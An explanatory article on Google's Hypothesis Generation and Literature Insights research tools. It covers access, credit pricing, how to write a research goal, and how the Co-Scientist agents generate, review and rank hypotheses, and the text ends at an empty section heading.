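# Google's Hypothesis Generation and Literature Insights Tools for Researchers

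## What Google released in May 2026

On 19 May 2026, Google announced two experimental online tools, Hypothesis Generation and Literature Insights, as part of Gemini for Science, its collection of AI tools for scientists. Hypothesis Generation takes a researcher's description of an unsolved problem and returns a ranked list of proposed explanations or approaches, with citations to published work. This can take up to several hours. Literature Insights searches for papers, arranges them in comparison tables, answers questions about them and turns them into reports, slide decks or audio.

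Google intends both tools for researchers "planning downstream experiments or developing computational methods", according to its Intended Use Policy. Life scientists have done most of the early testing, but the company also offers the tools for physics, chemistry and computer science. It asks users to treat the output as a starting point for further research and does not approve it for clinical use.

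### The problem Google describes

In *Gemini for Science*, the 19 May announcement, Kohli and Matias say the tools are needed because "no human can synthesise the millions of papers published annually". They give no source for "millions" and no more exact figure. They say breakthroughs often come from connecting findings in different places, and they worry that a scientist who can read only a sliver of the literature will miss the connections.

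Google's researchers had made the same case a year earlier in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025). They described a "breadth and depth conundrum" in which scientists need increasingly narrow expertise, while many advances require knowledge from several fields. Their example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, for which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won a Nobel Prize after combining microbiology, genetics and molecular biology.

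The case for these tools rests on two claims. The first, that scientists cannot keep up with their reading, is one few scientists would dispute. The second is that good hypotheses are scarce and that the search for them holds science back. Google's own later research complicates this second claim. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists about their use of AI in general, not these two tools in particular. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. These are self-reports, but a laboratory that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from a longer list. Hypothesis Generation would be useful to such a laboratory for its ranking, if the ranking puts the ideas most worth testing at the top.

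### The announcement

Google presented Gemini for Science at I/O, its annual developer conference. It released the two tools on Google Labs, its site for trial products, along with a third experiment called Computational Discovery. Computational Discovery writes thousands of variations of a computer program and scores them in parallel. It is for problems that a program can address and whose solutions can be scored numerically, such as forecasting solar power or the spread of a disease.

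Google also launched Science Skills, a package that lets AI coding tools use more than 30 life-science databases and programs, including the protein database UniProt. Researchers use it on platforms such as Google Antigravity, where AI systems write and run software. Google has since extended Antigravity towards literature work, which Literature Insights also does. On 1 December 2026, *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) introduced two additions, Dataset Curator and Citation Checker, which help scientists assemble datasets and verify citations.

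Companies and public laboratories get access separately, through Google Cloud. The drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories were already using a private preview of a business version of Co-Scientist, the research system behind Hypothesis Generation.

Google planned to give individual researchers access gradually. Kohli and Matias wrote that this would begin on the day of the announcement, while Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a post published the same day, said Hypothesis Generation would roll out "in the coming weeks". Researchers register their interest, and Google selects who gets access. On the Google Labs front page, *Google's home for AI experiments*, all three science experiments have a "Learn More" button, while most of the other products have "Try It Now".

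### The technology in outline

Both tools use a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. The trained model then produces an answer by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. Gemini is Google's family of language models.

A language model on its own does not look facts up. It produces text that is probable given its training, which can be false. Confident false statements of this kind are called hallucinations, and a familiar example is a reference to a paper that does not exist. Hallucination is a particular problem in a tool for generating hypotheses, since an idea may be missing from the literature because it is wrong, and its absence will make it look original.

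The main remedy is grounding, which means tying the model's statements to documents that a reader can check. In the common form, grounding by retrieval, software searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them. Hypothesis Generation searches the literature as it works. The chat in Literature Insights draws on a corpus, the papers the researcher has collected.

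There is some evidence that this helps. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared versions of their system with and without particular components. They found that giving the reviewing component access to search tools effectively prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. They still list hallucination among the system's limitations. Even with search tools, the system may miss the decisive paper, the paper may be wrong, or the model may misstate a passage it was given.

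The reviewing component is an agent, meaning a language model given a role, instructions and tools such as web search to carry out one part of a larger task. The agents in a system can use the same model. In the version of Co-Scientist that Gottweis and colleagues tested, the same generation of Gemini wrote, criticised and compared the hypotheses, with different instructions for each job. A supervising agent decided which job to run next and how much computing power to give it.

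This division of labour uses a lot of computation by design. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computation to train it or more while it works on a particular question. The second kind is called test-time compute. Co-Scientist uses far more of it than a chatbot that replies at once, because it drafts many hypotheses, searches for evidence on each, compares them in pairs and rewrites the better ones. Google DeepMind puts most of the system's computation into checking hypotheses rather than writing them. Gottweis and colleagues found that hypotheses from later in the process scored higher than earlier ones and that the scores had not levelled off, though the scores came from the system's own comparisons.

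### From Co-Scientist to Hypothesis Generation

Google first described the system on 19 February 2025, under the name "AI co-scientist", and released a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) that month. Gottweis and Natarajan presented it as a collaborator that goes beyond summarising papers to propose new hypotheses and experimental plans. Only research organisations could apply to use it, through Google's Trusted Tester Program.

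*Nature* received the manuscript on 20 March 2025, accepted it on 11 May 2026 and published it on 19 May, the day of the product announcement. Gottweis and colleagues had by then tried the system on three biomedical problems: new uses for existing drugs against leukaemia, treatment targets for liver fibrosis, and the spread of antibiotic resistance among bacteria. Also on 19 May, *Nature* published a paper on Robin, a comparable system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its makers applied it to drug discovery, including a search for treatments for a common cause of blindness. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams intend a scientist to remain involved throughout.

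Because of the long review, the paper's experiments are older than its discussion. The discussion mentions models as recent as Gemini 3 and GPT 5.4, but the experiments used Gemini 2.0, and the rival models in the comparisons dated from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Google had reached Gemini 4 by November 2026.

### From NotebookLM to Literature Insights

Literature Insights descends from NotebookLM, a consumer product that Google introduced in 2023 as Project Tailwind, an experiment in which a language model answered questions from documents the user supplied. NotebookLM became one of the company's more popular AI products, with over 30 million users by the summer of 2026. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) announced the new name on 16 July 2026 but described the product as otherwise the same. Google's instructions for Hypothesis Generation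 still use the name NotebookLM.

NotebookLM worked best for people who already had their documents. A scientist starting on an unfamiliar question usually does not, and would have had to find the papers elsewhere first. Literature Insights adds a search of the scientific literature, then puts the results in a table whose columns the researcher can define, such as the sample size of each study or the dose of a drug. Google had added tables to NotebookLM in December 2025. The chat, slide decks, and audio and video summaries also come from NotebookLM.

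In *Do better research with NotebookLM*, Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026) announced on 8 June that NotebookLM would run on Gemini 3.5, write and execute code for data analysis, and find web sources for users who had none. They do not mention Literature Insights, so it is unclear how much of the upgrade applies to that tool.

### The system that was tested and the product on offer

Hypothesis Generation uses the method described in the *Nature* paper on Co-Scientist, but the paper's results come from an earlier setup, which research teams used under closer expert guidance than an ordinary user will have. The two systems are easy to treat as one, and Google encourages this. Its help page, *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, asks researchers who publish results obtained with the tool to cite the *Nature* paper.

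| | Co-Scientist as Gottweis and colleagues tested it | Hypothesis Generation as Google describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.0 for every agent | Not stated |
| Input | Free text, from a short statement to hundreds of papers | A guided interview that produces a structured research goal |
| Computation | Tracked over the whole course of a run | A choice of Standard or Advanced Run, with no figures for either |
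| Role of experts | Guided the system and chose which hypotheses went to the laboratory | The user sets the goal and judges the report |

The product launched in May 2026 probably runs on a newer model than Gemini 2.0, which the experiments used, and the change probably improves it. Gottweis and colleagues designed Co-Scientist to accept newer models without being rebuilt, and they expect those models to produce better hypotheses. Google has not published results from repeating the experiments with a newer model.

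A run in Hypothesis Generation may use more or less computation than the research teams' runs did, and Google gives no figure for comparing them. Google recommends a Standard Run for quick results while a researcher is still refining the goal. If longer runs produce better hypotheses, as the paper suggests, a Standard Run may produce weaker results than the research teams saw. Hypothesis Generation may also lack some of the specialised tools. Google DeepMind says that Co-Scientist can use AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, but that it is testing this only in selected research collaborations.

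In the first leukaemia experiments, cancer specialists received the system's thirty top-ranked drug candidates, and five were then tested in the laboratory. The success rate among those five therefore reflects the specialists' judgement as well as the system's ranking. Users who lack comparable expertise or work outside biomedicine may not get the same rate.

None of this evidence applies to Literature Insights, which doesn't use Co-Scientist's tournament or hypothesis-writing agents. The closest thing to a test of it is the evaluation that Wuellner and Bin Shafqat published with the June upgrade. That evaluation compares the new NotebookLM with the previous version on a general mix of tasks, so it doesn't measure how many of the relevant papers Literature Insights finds or how often its table cells are wrong.

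## Getting access and running a research goal

Researchers request access to either tool by filling in an interest form on the Gemini for Science page of Google Labs. Quartz reported at launch that the same form covers Hypothesis Generation, Literature Insights and Computational Discovery. Google says that submitting the form does not guarantee access. It e-mails further instructions to the people it selects.

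Google's help page does not explain how the company chooses who gets access. The Google Labs policy describes the intended users as scientific researchers and does not require a particular degree or position. Seniority may not matter much, since Kohli and Matias write that testers of Google's science systems range from PhD students to Nobel laureates.

Google recommends a desktop computer, the Chrome browser and a stable internet connection for the best experience, so other browsers may still work, but less well.

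### Who can use the tools now

In late August 2026, three months after the launch, Google's help page still described only one way to get access to Hypothesis Generation, which was to fill out the form. A month later, Google Labs still directed people interested in either tool to the registration page.

Google has not made clear which countries' researchers it admits. In August 2026, its list of country and age restrictions for subscription features had no entry for Hypothesis Generation or Literature Insights, but this does not mean that the tools are open worldwide. A researcher outside the United States can only register and wait. The help page also does not specify whether the tools work with accounts managed by a university or company, which many scientists use for their work.

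Google's subscription listings make it less clear who can use Hypothesis Generation. Google sells individuals three paid AI plans, Google AI Plus, Google AI Pro and Google AI Ultra, each including more than the last. In June 2026, it listed Hypothesis Generation as a benefit of Ultra but not Pro. By October, it listed the tool under Plus, where the name runs on from the end of an entry about photo editing.

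| Plan | Hypothesis Generation among the benefits | Can members buy AI credits? | Documents per notebook in NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Plus | Yes, in October 2026 | No | 100 |
| Google AI Pro | No, in June 2026 | Yes | 300 |
| Google AI Ultra | Yes, in June 2026 | Yes | 600 |

It would be odd for Google to offer a feature on its smallest and largest plans but not the middle one. The most likely explanation is that Google extended the benefit to more plans between June and October.

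It is less clear whether a subscription gives a researcher access. The August help page mentions only the form, although Ultra already included the tool by then. Google describes the Plus benefits as "more access" to the listed features, which suggests that people without a plan can have some access and that subscribers get a larger allowance. If so, subscribers still need Google to select them. Or Google may have opened the tool to subscribers in the autumn. Researchers should confirm that their account can open Hypothesis Generation before buying a plan just for that tool.

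Literature Insights does not appear among the benefits of any of the three plans. The interest form is the only way Google has described for individuals to get access to it.

### What AI credits cost

At least some runs of Hypothesis Generation seem to cost AI credits, because Google's help page explains how to get credits refunded when a run fails. Google sells these credits to subscribers who have used up their plan's allowance. The page doesn't mention credits anywhere else, and it doesn't specify how many a run costs or whether every user has to pay.

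In January 2026 Google charged $25 for 2,500 credits, $50 for 5,000 and $200 for 20,000, or one cent per credit in every pack. It was still selling credits at those three prices at the end of May. In June it offered the same three pack sizes and restricted purchases to Pro and Ultra members. Plus members cannot buy credits, but they can spend any left over from an earlier plan. Google does not sell credits in Japan.

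A researcher can't work out the price of a run from this information. The only products Google names when explaining what credits are for are Google Flow, which makes videos, and Google Antigravity, though it also mentions "other products where AI credits are supported". In Antigravity, the charge depends on the model and the complexity of the request. Google has not published a similar rule for Hypothesis Generation, but if it charges in the same way, a long run will cost more than a short one.

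A researcher with access should check their credit balance before and after a first run to see how many credits it uses. Anyone including the tool in a grant budget will need that figure, and for now they have to find it themselves.

### The route for organisations

Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories use the business version of Co-Scientist through Google Cloud. The laboratories use it as part of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to research. Google also named BASF and Klarna in its May announcement, but they use a different system, AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs.

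An organisation may prefer this route because it wants to keep its data within its own systems. Google Cloud advertised a conference session, *Accelerate R&D with Gemini-based agents Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve*, on how customers use the system inside their own secure cloud environment. A drug company has good reason to want this, since its research goal can reveal which disease it is working on and which approaches have already failed.

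The contract terms have also become less restrictive for businesses. Under the November 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers could use Co-Scientist only for evaluation and testing unless Google agreed otherwise in writing. They could not use it commercially or show its output to a third party. A company bound by those terms would have needed permission to send a hypothesis to an outside laboratory for testing. By July 2026, Google Cloud had classed Co-Scientist as a paid preview product and exempted it from these restrictions.

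At the May launch, organisations could not simply sign up for the private preview, but Google DeepMind said it hoped to admit more Google Cloud customers soon.

### The interview and the research goal

In Hypothesis Generation, a researcher types a problem or an existing hypothesis into a box. New users can first look at worked case studies lower on the page. Google is adding more of these with scientists' help.

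Before the tool starts work, an agent interviews the researcher to get the information it still needs, while a panel on the right shows which parts of the research goal are complete. The agent then writes a final specification for the researcher to open and review. Google advises users to be as precise as possible and to treat the exchange as a conversation with "a highly competent collaborator".

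The research goal has four elements:

- **Research Challenge** is the problem itself, with any specific targets and a statement of what would count as success.
- **Focus Area** names the fields or lines of explanation that the system should explore.
- **Preferences** set out how the researcher wants the work done and what limits a solution must respect.
- **Title** is optional. The tool suggests one, and the researcher can change it.

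Google's examples of a challenge include looking for the mechanism behind an effect, choosing the best candidates to test, predicting what would happen next, and finding a way to reverse a biological outcome. A researcher can also ask for a design or an alternative strategy. Someone who already has an idea can ask the system to evaluate the rationale for it or look for reasons it would fail. A laboratory with a long backlog of untested hypotheses might get more from those last two requests than from asking for new hypotheses.

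It helps to decide early whether to ask for mechanisms or candidates, because the two kinds of answer are hard to compare. A list of mechanisms gives a laboratory several explanations to tell apart by experiment, while a list of candidates gives it things to order and test but may not explain why any of them would work.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a group that studies wine yeast wants to know why some fermentations stop while there is still sugar in the juice, which winemakers call a stuck fermentation. The group first thinks of asking, "Why do wine fermentations get stuck?"

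That question is too broad to justify several hours of computing. Textbooks already list the common causes, such as nitrogen shortage, alcohol's toxicity to the yeast, and sudden temperature changes. A system that searches the literature could reasonably return the same list.

The group's question leaves out useful details that the group already knows. In its trials, yeast strain A stops fermenting when the alcohol reaches about 13% and leaves a lot of fructose behind, although most of the cells are still alive. Strain B finishes fermenting the same juice at the same temperature. The group has also measured the nitrogen and found plenty. These details rule out several easy answers, and the difference between the strains gives the system something specific to explain.

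| Element | First attempt | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Research Challenge | Find out why wine fermentations get stuck | Propose mechanisms that would make strain A stop consuming fructose at about 13% alcohol while strain B finishes the same juice. A successful answer predicts a difference between the strains that we can measure before A stops. |
| Focus Area | Yeast biology | Proteins that carry sugar into the cell; damage to the cell membrane from alcohol; chemical signals from bacteria in the juice |
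| Preferences | None | Leave out nitrogen shortage, which we have measured. Propose experiments that take less than a month and need only small fermenters, sugar measurements and gene-expression sequencing. |
| Title | Wine project | Fructose uptake in strains A and B |

The most important change is the definition of success. With the first version, almost any plausible paragraph about yeast would count as an answer. The second requires a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, so the group can discard ideas without one before starting fermenter experiments.

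However, a precise goal can steer the system away from the answer, as the three focus areas would if strain A actually stops because it runs short of a vitamin. The instruction to leave out nitrogen is reliable only if the group's measurement is, and the system is unlikely to check it. The group should therefore include in its preferences only what it knows, not what it assumes. Limits on time and equipment are safer to include because the group is a better source for those than any literature search.

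### Starting a run

Once the specification is ready, the researcher clicks "Configure Run" and chooses either a Standard Run or an Advanced Run. The Standard Run is for refining the goal. Google says the Advanced Run will give a deeper analysis and perhaps more varied or nuanced suggestions.

A Hypothesis Generation run can take several hours, and Google emails the user when the report is ready. This wait is the main practical difference from an ordinary chatbot, where a user can correct a badly worded question in seconds. If a misunderstanding isn't caught during the interview, the user may lose an afternoon, so it helps to read the final specification carefully before starting the run.

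Each user can have up to three Standard Runs and one Advanced Run in progress at once. Google says this is because every run needs significant computing power. The help page lists no daily or monthly limit on runs, though credits or a plan's allowance may impose one.

Three simultaneous Standard Runs are enough for a useful comparison. The yeast group could submit its goal once as written, once without the focus areas, and once without the instruction about nitrogen. If the same idea ranked near the top each time, the group would know that it did not depend on those choices. The idea could still be wrong, since all three runs use the same system and much the same literature. If the lists differed sharply, the group would learn which choice was causing the difference and could settle that choice before using an Advanced Run.

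When a run fails, Google may refund the credits. The researcher has to request the refund from Google One Support, the help service for Google's subscriptions, and the run must be marked "Failed" in the list of recent runs. A run that finishes with a poor report does not qualify. Google notes that the status can lag, so a researcher whose report seems to be missing should refresh the page first.

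### Reading the goal report

A run produces a goal report with four tabs. **Ideas** lists all the research proposals, ranked by Elo rating, a score based on comparisons between pairs of hypotheses. **Knowledge Base** collects technical background and findings from the research. **Summary** gives an overview of the run, and **Run Specifications** records its parameters and constraints.

It makes more sense to start with Run Specifications than with the top-ranked ideas, especially if the goal has gone through several versions, because a high rank means little if the system answered a slightly different question. The Knowledge Base is a good place for a specialist to look next. If it leaves out a well-known result in the field, the ideas may have the same gap.

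The tool also sorts the proposals into two groups, "High Potential" and "Non-Viable". On the help page, Google does not explain how the tool decides between them or mention a middle group for ideas that are uncertain or merely expensive to test. Researchers should read the labels as the system's opinion.

The rejected ideas are also worth reading. A laboratory may find its own favourite among them, perhaps rejected for a reason that nobody there had considered. The system may also have rejected an idea by mistake, for instance by relying on an experiment that the researcher knows to be unreliable. A specialist can often spot such an error quickly, and competitors who use the same tool may be less likely to think of an idea that it wrongly dismissed.

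The researcher can click "Open Agent" to discuss the report in a chat. Google suggests using it to explore particular ideas and weigh trade-offs. For example, the yeast group might ask which of two proposed experiments would better distinguish a transport problem from membrane damage. Google does not say whether the agent can look up new papers or revise the ranking, so a researcher who learns something important in the chat may need to edit the goal and run it again. The tool keeps drafts, runs in progress and past goals in one list with their creation dates.

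### Sharing and exporting

The researcher can download a copy of the report, create a link to it for colleagues, or open it in NotebookLM.

To create a link to the report, the researcher has to turn on "Enable public sharing". The help page describes no way to limit the link to named people, so it is safest to assume that anyone who obtains it can read the report. This could matter a great deal for unpublished work, because in many countries an inventor who publicly discloses an idea before applying for a patent can lose the right to one. Access is easier to control if the researcher sends colleagues a downloaded copy instead.

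NotebookLM is the better choice for checking a report against other material. Researchers can combine the report with other documents, such as the papers it cites or the laboratory's own notes, and ask follow-up questions. Even on the smallest paid plan, a notebook should have room for the sources behind a handful of leading ideas.

### Citing the tool

Google supplies a reference to the *Nature* paper in several standard styles. Researchers who publish results should cite the paper and add a dated statement on AI use to the methods section. Google suggests saying that the "system was used during hypothesis and experimental design generation and prioritization".

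The suggested sentence is a reasonable minimum, but it would not let a reader reconstruct what happened. The paper describes an earlier setup, so only the date indicates which version of the product was used. The sentence also doesn't show whether the tool generated the hypothesis or assessed one the researchers already had.

Authors can easily fill most of these gaps by stating whether they used a Standard or an Advanced Run, reproducing the research goal, and reporting where the hypothesis they tested ranked and how many others they passed over. The downloaded report contains much of this and could go in the paper's supplementary material. The rank is especially useful because success with the top-ranked hypothesis is better evidence for the ranking than success with one an expert picked from far down the list.

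## How the agents write, review and revise hypotheses

Co-Scientist uses six specialised agents to write, review, compare and revise hypotheses in a cycle. Gottweis and colleagues describe each agent in the methods section of their *Nature* paper. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of that paper, also includes some of the agents' instructions and samples of their output.

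Most of the samples concern amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles. Specialists checked them, but the researchers warn that the samples may still contain errors and that nobody should read them as suggestions for treatment. The wording of the research goal varies slightly between samples, so they may not all come from the same run.

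### From a goal to a plan

In the ALS example, a scientist asked for a new hypothesis about what causes the disease, with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment to test it. The hypothesis had to involve the nuclear pore complex, a gateway through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. It also had to involve phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group to a protein, which can change how the protein behaves.

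Co-Scientist reduced this request to a short plan listing preferences (a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism), attributes (novelty and feasibility) and constraints (the hypothesis should be correct and novel). The plan does not mention nuclear pores, but most of the agents' prompts also include the goal itself.

Five default criteria apply to every goal. A hypothesis should fit the request, have no obvious flaws, be new, be testable within the scientist's limits and be safe. Any contradiction of earlier findings must be stated and justified.

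The researcher's preferences also affect the ranking. Gottweis and colleagues published prompts with the preprint, and those for writing, comparing and revising hypotheses all include the same preferences. If Hypothesis Generation works the same way, a researcher who asks for cheap experiments may find a good idea far down the list because it would be expensive to test.

### How the Supervisor divides the work

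The Supervisor agent uses the plan to create a queue of tasks, such as writing or reviewing a hypothesis. Several worker programs take tasks from the queue, each acting as whichever agent its task requires. They run at the same time without waiting for one another, so one can search for papers on a new idea while another reviews an old one.

The Supervisor periodically counts the hypotheses and how many still need a review. It also checks how far the tournament has progressed and whether new ideas or revisions of existing ones are doing better. It uses this information to give each agent a weight, then samples which agents run next according to those weights. If revisions are doing well, for example, it can schedule more of them. The same information helps it decide when to stop.

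A language model can use information from an earlier task only if that information is in its input. Co-Scientist therefore saves the state of the run in a store called context memory, which the agents use in later rounds. A run can take hours, and the saved state also lets it restart if part of the system fails.

Two runs on the same goal can produce different lists because the scheduling and the model's writing both involve chance. If the wine-yeast group in the earlier example compares three versions of its goal, some of the differences between the lists will probably be due to chance rather than wording. The group could get an idea of how large the chance differences are by submitting one version twice.

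### Writing the first hypotheses

The Generation agent starts from the goal and the criteria, and can produce a hypothesis in four ways. One is a literature search, in which the agent searches the web, reads and summarises articles, then writes a hypothesis from its notes. Its instructions call for the hypothesis to include specific entities, such as named proteins, a mechanism and an expected outcome, in enough detail for experts in the field.

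The agent can also simulate a debate among experts. It first proposes three hypotheses. In each later turn, it asks questions, looks for weaknesses and ends with an improved version. A debate usually lasts three to five turns, with a maximum of ten. One model plays all the experts, so the debate makes it reconsider its draft but does not add an independent opinion.

Another method builds a hypothesis from smaller claims. The agent looks for testable assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true, breaks them down further, then combines them into a complete hypothesis. In later rounds, the agent can also read the existing hypotheses and a summary of the research so far to look for neglected areas.

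For ALS, the agent proposed that stress in a cell chemically changes two proteins in the nuclear pore, Nup98 and Nup62. The changed proteins would then trap TDP-43, a protein that builds up in the wrong part of affected nerve cells in most people with the disease. TDP-43 would collect at the pore and disrupt transport into and out of the nucleus.

The agent also proposed an experiment in which researchers would grow motor neurons from reprogrammed cells of patients and healthy people, stress the neurons with heat or chemicals, and measure changes to the two proteins. Naming the proteins makes the hypothesis easier to disprove, because a laboratory could find that stress leaves both unchanged. A general claim that stress damages the nuclear pore would be much harder to rule out.

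### Six kinds of review

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It takes a hypothesis, sometimes with articles or earlier reviews, and produces a written critique that the other agents can use. It has six kinds of review:

| Review | What the agent does | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Discards hypotheses that are clearly flawed, already known or unsuitable, with a first check on safety | The model's own knowledge, without a search |
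| Full | Judges correctness, quality and novelty | Articles from a web search |
| Deep verification | Splits the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one | The hypothesis and other reviews of it |
| Observation | Looks for earlier experimental results that the hypothesis would explain | Published findings |
| Simulation | Works through the mechanism or the experiment step by step to find where it could fail | The model's own knowledge |
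| Recurrent, or tournament | Adjusts the full reviews to cover problems that keep coming up | Earlier reviews and tournament results |

The initial review saves computation because the system doesn't search the literature for ideas that are obviously bad. An unusual but correct idea may also be most likely to be rejected at this stage, since the agent has no papers to check its first judgment against.

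In its full review of the ALS hypothesis, the agent found plenty of earlier work on misplaced TDP-43 and on faulty transport through the nuclear pore. The new part, according to the agent, was the idea that stress changes Nup98 and Nup62 and that these changes trap TDP-43. It also counted the inclusion of several kinds of stress as new, partly because an earlier version of the hypothesis had covered only one. That comparison doesn't show whether including them is new to the literature.

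The agent found a more serious problem with the hypothesis, which gave no strong reason why the mechanism would harm motor neurons in particular. Many kinds of cells experience stress and have nuclear pores, so an explanation of ALS has to account for why motor neurons die.

The observation review asks whether a hypothesis would explain results that scientists already have. For each article, the agent lists the relevant observations and considers whether they would occur if the hypothesis were true. It then chooses one of five verdicts:

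- The observations already have a known explanation.
- Another explanation is more likely.
- The hypothesis supplies a missing piece.
- The observations are neutral.
- The observations disprove the hypothesis.

The observation review often finds nothing important, and it found nothing for the ALS hypothesis. In a sample on antibiotic resistance, it found support for the idea that small packages released by bacteria help spread certain genetic elements between species, because bacteria that carry these elements readily release such packages. But other explanations also fit that fact, so a favourable observation review is weak evidence for any one explanation.

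The simulation review assumes that advanced language models may have learned enough about how the world works to predict scientific phenomena. Gottweis and colleagues state this assumption but report no separate test results for the review. The review could still help find an impractical step in an experiment, but a successful simulation should not count as experimental support.

Scientists using the research system could add their own reviews and enter their own hypotheses in the tournament. On its help page for Hypothesis Generation, Google describes no way to add a review during a run. A researcher who knows of a serious objection should therefore put it in the research goal.

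### Checking a hypothesis one assumption at a time

Deep verification is the most detailed of the reviews. The agent lists the assumptions behind a hypothesis and breaks each into smaller ones. It judges each of these on its own, out of context, then collects the reasons the hypothesis might fail. This can expose a weak step that sounds convincing as part of a longer argument.

When the agent finds an incorrect assumption, it also judges whether the hypothesis depends on it. If the mechanism needs the false assumption, the system can filter the hypothesis out. If the mistake is in the proposed experiment and the mechanism could still be right, a later revision can correct the experiment.

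The ALS hypothesis assumes that Nup98 and Nup62 interact with TDP-43 at the nuclear pore. The agent split this into separate claims about Nup98 and Nup62, because the evidence might support only one. It also concluded that the evidence strongly supported the assumption that stress causes the two chemical changes, phosphorylation and the attachment of a sugar molecule.

That conclusion gives the hypothesis less support than it seems to. The hypothesis needs the changes to happen to Nup98 and Nup62, but the evidence in the published sample concerned other proteins, and the studies of the sugar attachment disagreed about whether stress increases or decreases it. The agent's full review had recognised this and called for an experiment to test whether those changes occur. The deep verification simplified an assumption so that it could stand alone, which made it easier to satisfy. A researcher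 reading such a review should check that each assumption is still as specific as the original hypothesis.

In another version of deep verification, the agent asks probing questions and answers them. One sample concerned reparixin, a drug that blocks the receptors CXCR1 and CXCR2, as a possible treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia. The agent asked why blocking these receptors alone would be enough when the cancer has many other ways to survive.

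An oncologist might well ask the same question. The agent answered it leniently, drawing largely on the proposal itself. It conceded that many patients would probably need a combination of drugs, but judged the study plan a methodical way to find out. It offered no evidence that reparixin would work on its own, so anyone deciding whether to fund the study would still have to settle the original objection.

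### Grouping and revising the hypotheses

As hypotheses accumulate, the Proximity agent calculates how similar they are in light of the research goal and produces a graph that links related ones. Co-Scientist uses the graph to remove duplicates and show the scientist a varied selection. The Ranking agent, which runs the tournament, also uses it to match similar hypotheses against each other.

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on highly ranked ones. It can search for papers to fill gaps in the reasoning, repair inconsistencies or make an experiment more practical. It can also simplify an idea, combine the best parts of several, or use one as inspiration for something new. It sometimes deliberately moves away from the existing ideas to avoid producing only small variations. When it does, its instructions are to use analogy and not simply combine existing methods.

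The Evolution agent keeps the original hypothesis unchanged and enters its revision in the tournament as a separate hypothesis, which competes for its own rank. Gottweis and colleagues chose this arrangement to protect good hypotheses from bad revisions, since a language model's rewrite may read better but lose the detail that made the idea testable.

The ALS hypothesis shows why it helps to have both versions. One criticism was that its focus on two pore proteins and two chemical changes might be too narrow. An obvious revision would include more proteins, but it would be harder to test, and other ideas on the same disease drew criticism for being vague. With both versions, the system can compare them instead of simply adopting the broader one.

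The drawback is that the agents can derive many proposals from one idea. Removing duplicates helps, but a goal report may still contain several proposals that share an original idea and therefore its mistakes. If five similar ideas appear near the top, a researcher should not treat them as independent arguments for the same mechanism.

### Feedback without retraining

Co-Scientist uses feedback to improve its later hypotheses without training the model further. The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and the tournament debates, then summarizes the recurring problems. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round, and Gemini can accept prompts long enough to hold it.

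In the ALS example, a very common criticism was that a proposed mechanism might be a consequence of the disease instead of its cause. The Meta-review agent recommended following cells over time to see which change came first, and blocking the proposed cause to see whether the damage still occurred. It also recommended that future hypotheses name specific molecules, explain why motor neurons are vulnerable, and avoid claiming to have found the "key switch" for ALS without strong evidence.

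Some of this advice is specific to the disease. Much of the rest, such as stating assumptions and including proper controls, would apply to almost any biomedical proposal. The general advice can still improve a draft, though a specialist will learn little from it.

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a search for ALS drugs. They suppose that 90% of reviews notice when a drug has trouble crossing the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances out of the brain. They write that the feedback ensures that every later review addresses the problem, but "ensures" is too strong, because a language model can overlook an instruction in a long prompt.

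If most reviews raise a mistaken objection, the Meta-review agent may pass it on to all later reviews. The designers partly guard against this by having the Generation agent use the feedback selectively, so that it doesn't write hypotheses merely to satisfy the reviewers.

At the end of the run, the Meta-review agent combines the leading hypotheses into a research overview. For ALS, the overview covered several broad areas, including damage to mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, and faulty transport through the nuclear pore. For each topic, the agent explained why it deserved attention, what to investigate and how an experiment might begin. For example, it suggested measuring the activity of OGG1, an enzyme that repairs mitochondrial DNA, in motor neurons grown from patients' cells.

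The agent can also format the overview as a grant application and suggest specialists to consult, with a reason for each. The Summary tab in Hypothesis Generation probably comes from this overview, although Google does not mention suggested contacts or grant formats on the help page.

### Search, databases and other tools

The agents can use databases as well as search the web. Databases are especially helpful when a goal has a limited set of possible answers, such as all approved drugs or all known receptors of a certain type, because they can keep the system from proposing something outside that set.

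Google DeepMind names UniProt and ChEMBL as databases that Co-Scientist currently uses. ChEMBL covers drug-like molecules and their biological effects. The research system can also search a private collection of papers and experimental data. This could be valuable to a laboratory with years of unpublished results, but Google's instructions for Hypothesis Generation describe no way to attach one.

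When reviewing hypotheses, Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so an idea may look new because the earlier work is available only to subscribers. Scientists also often leave failed experiments unpublished, so the literature search finds few negative results, and an idea may look promising even though it has already failed. A researcher with a university library account can search subscription journals for earlier work. Asking colleagues in the field may be a quicker way to learn about unpublished failures.

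### What the component tests found

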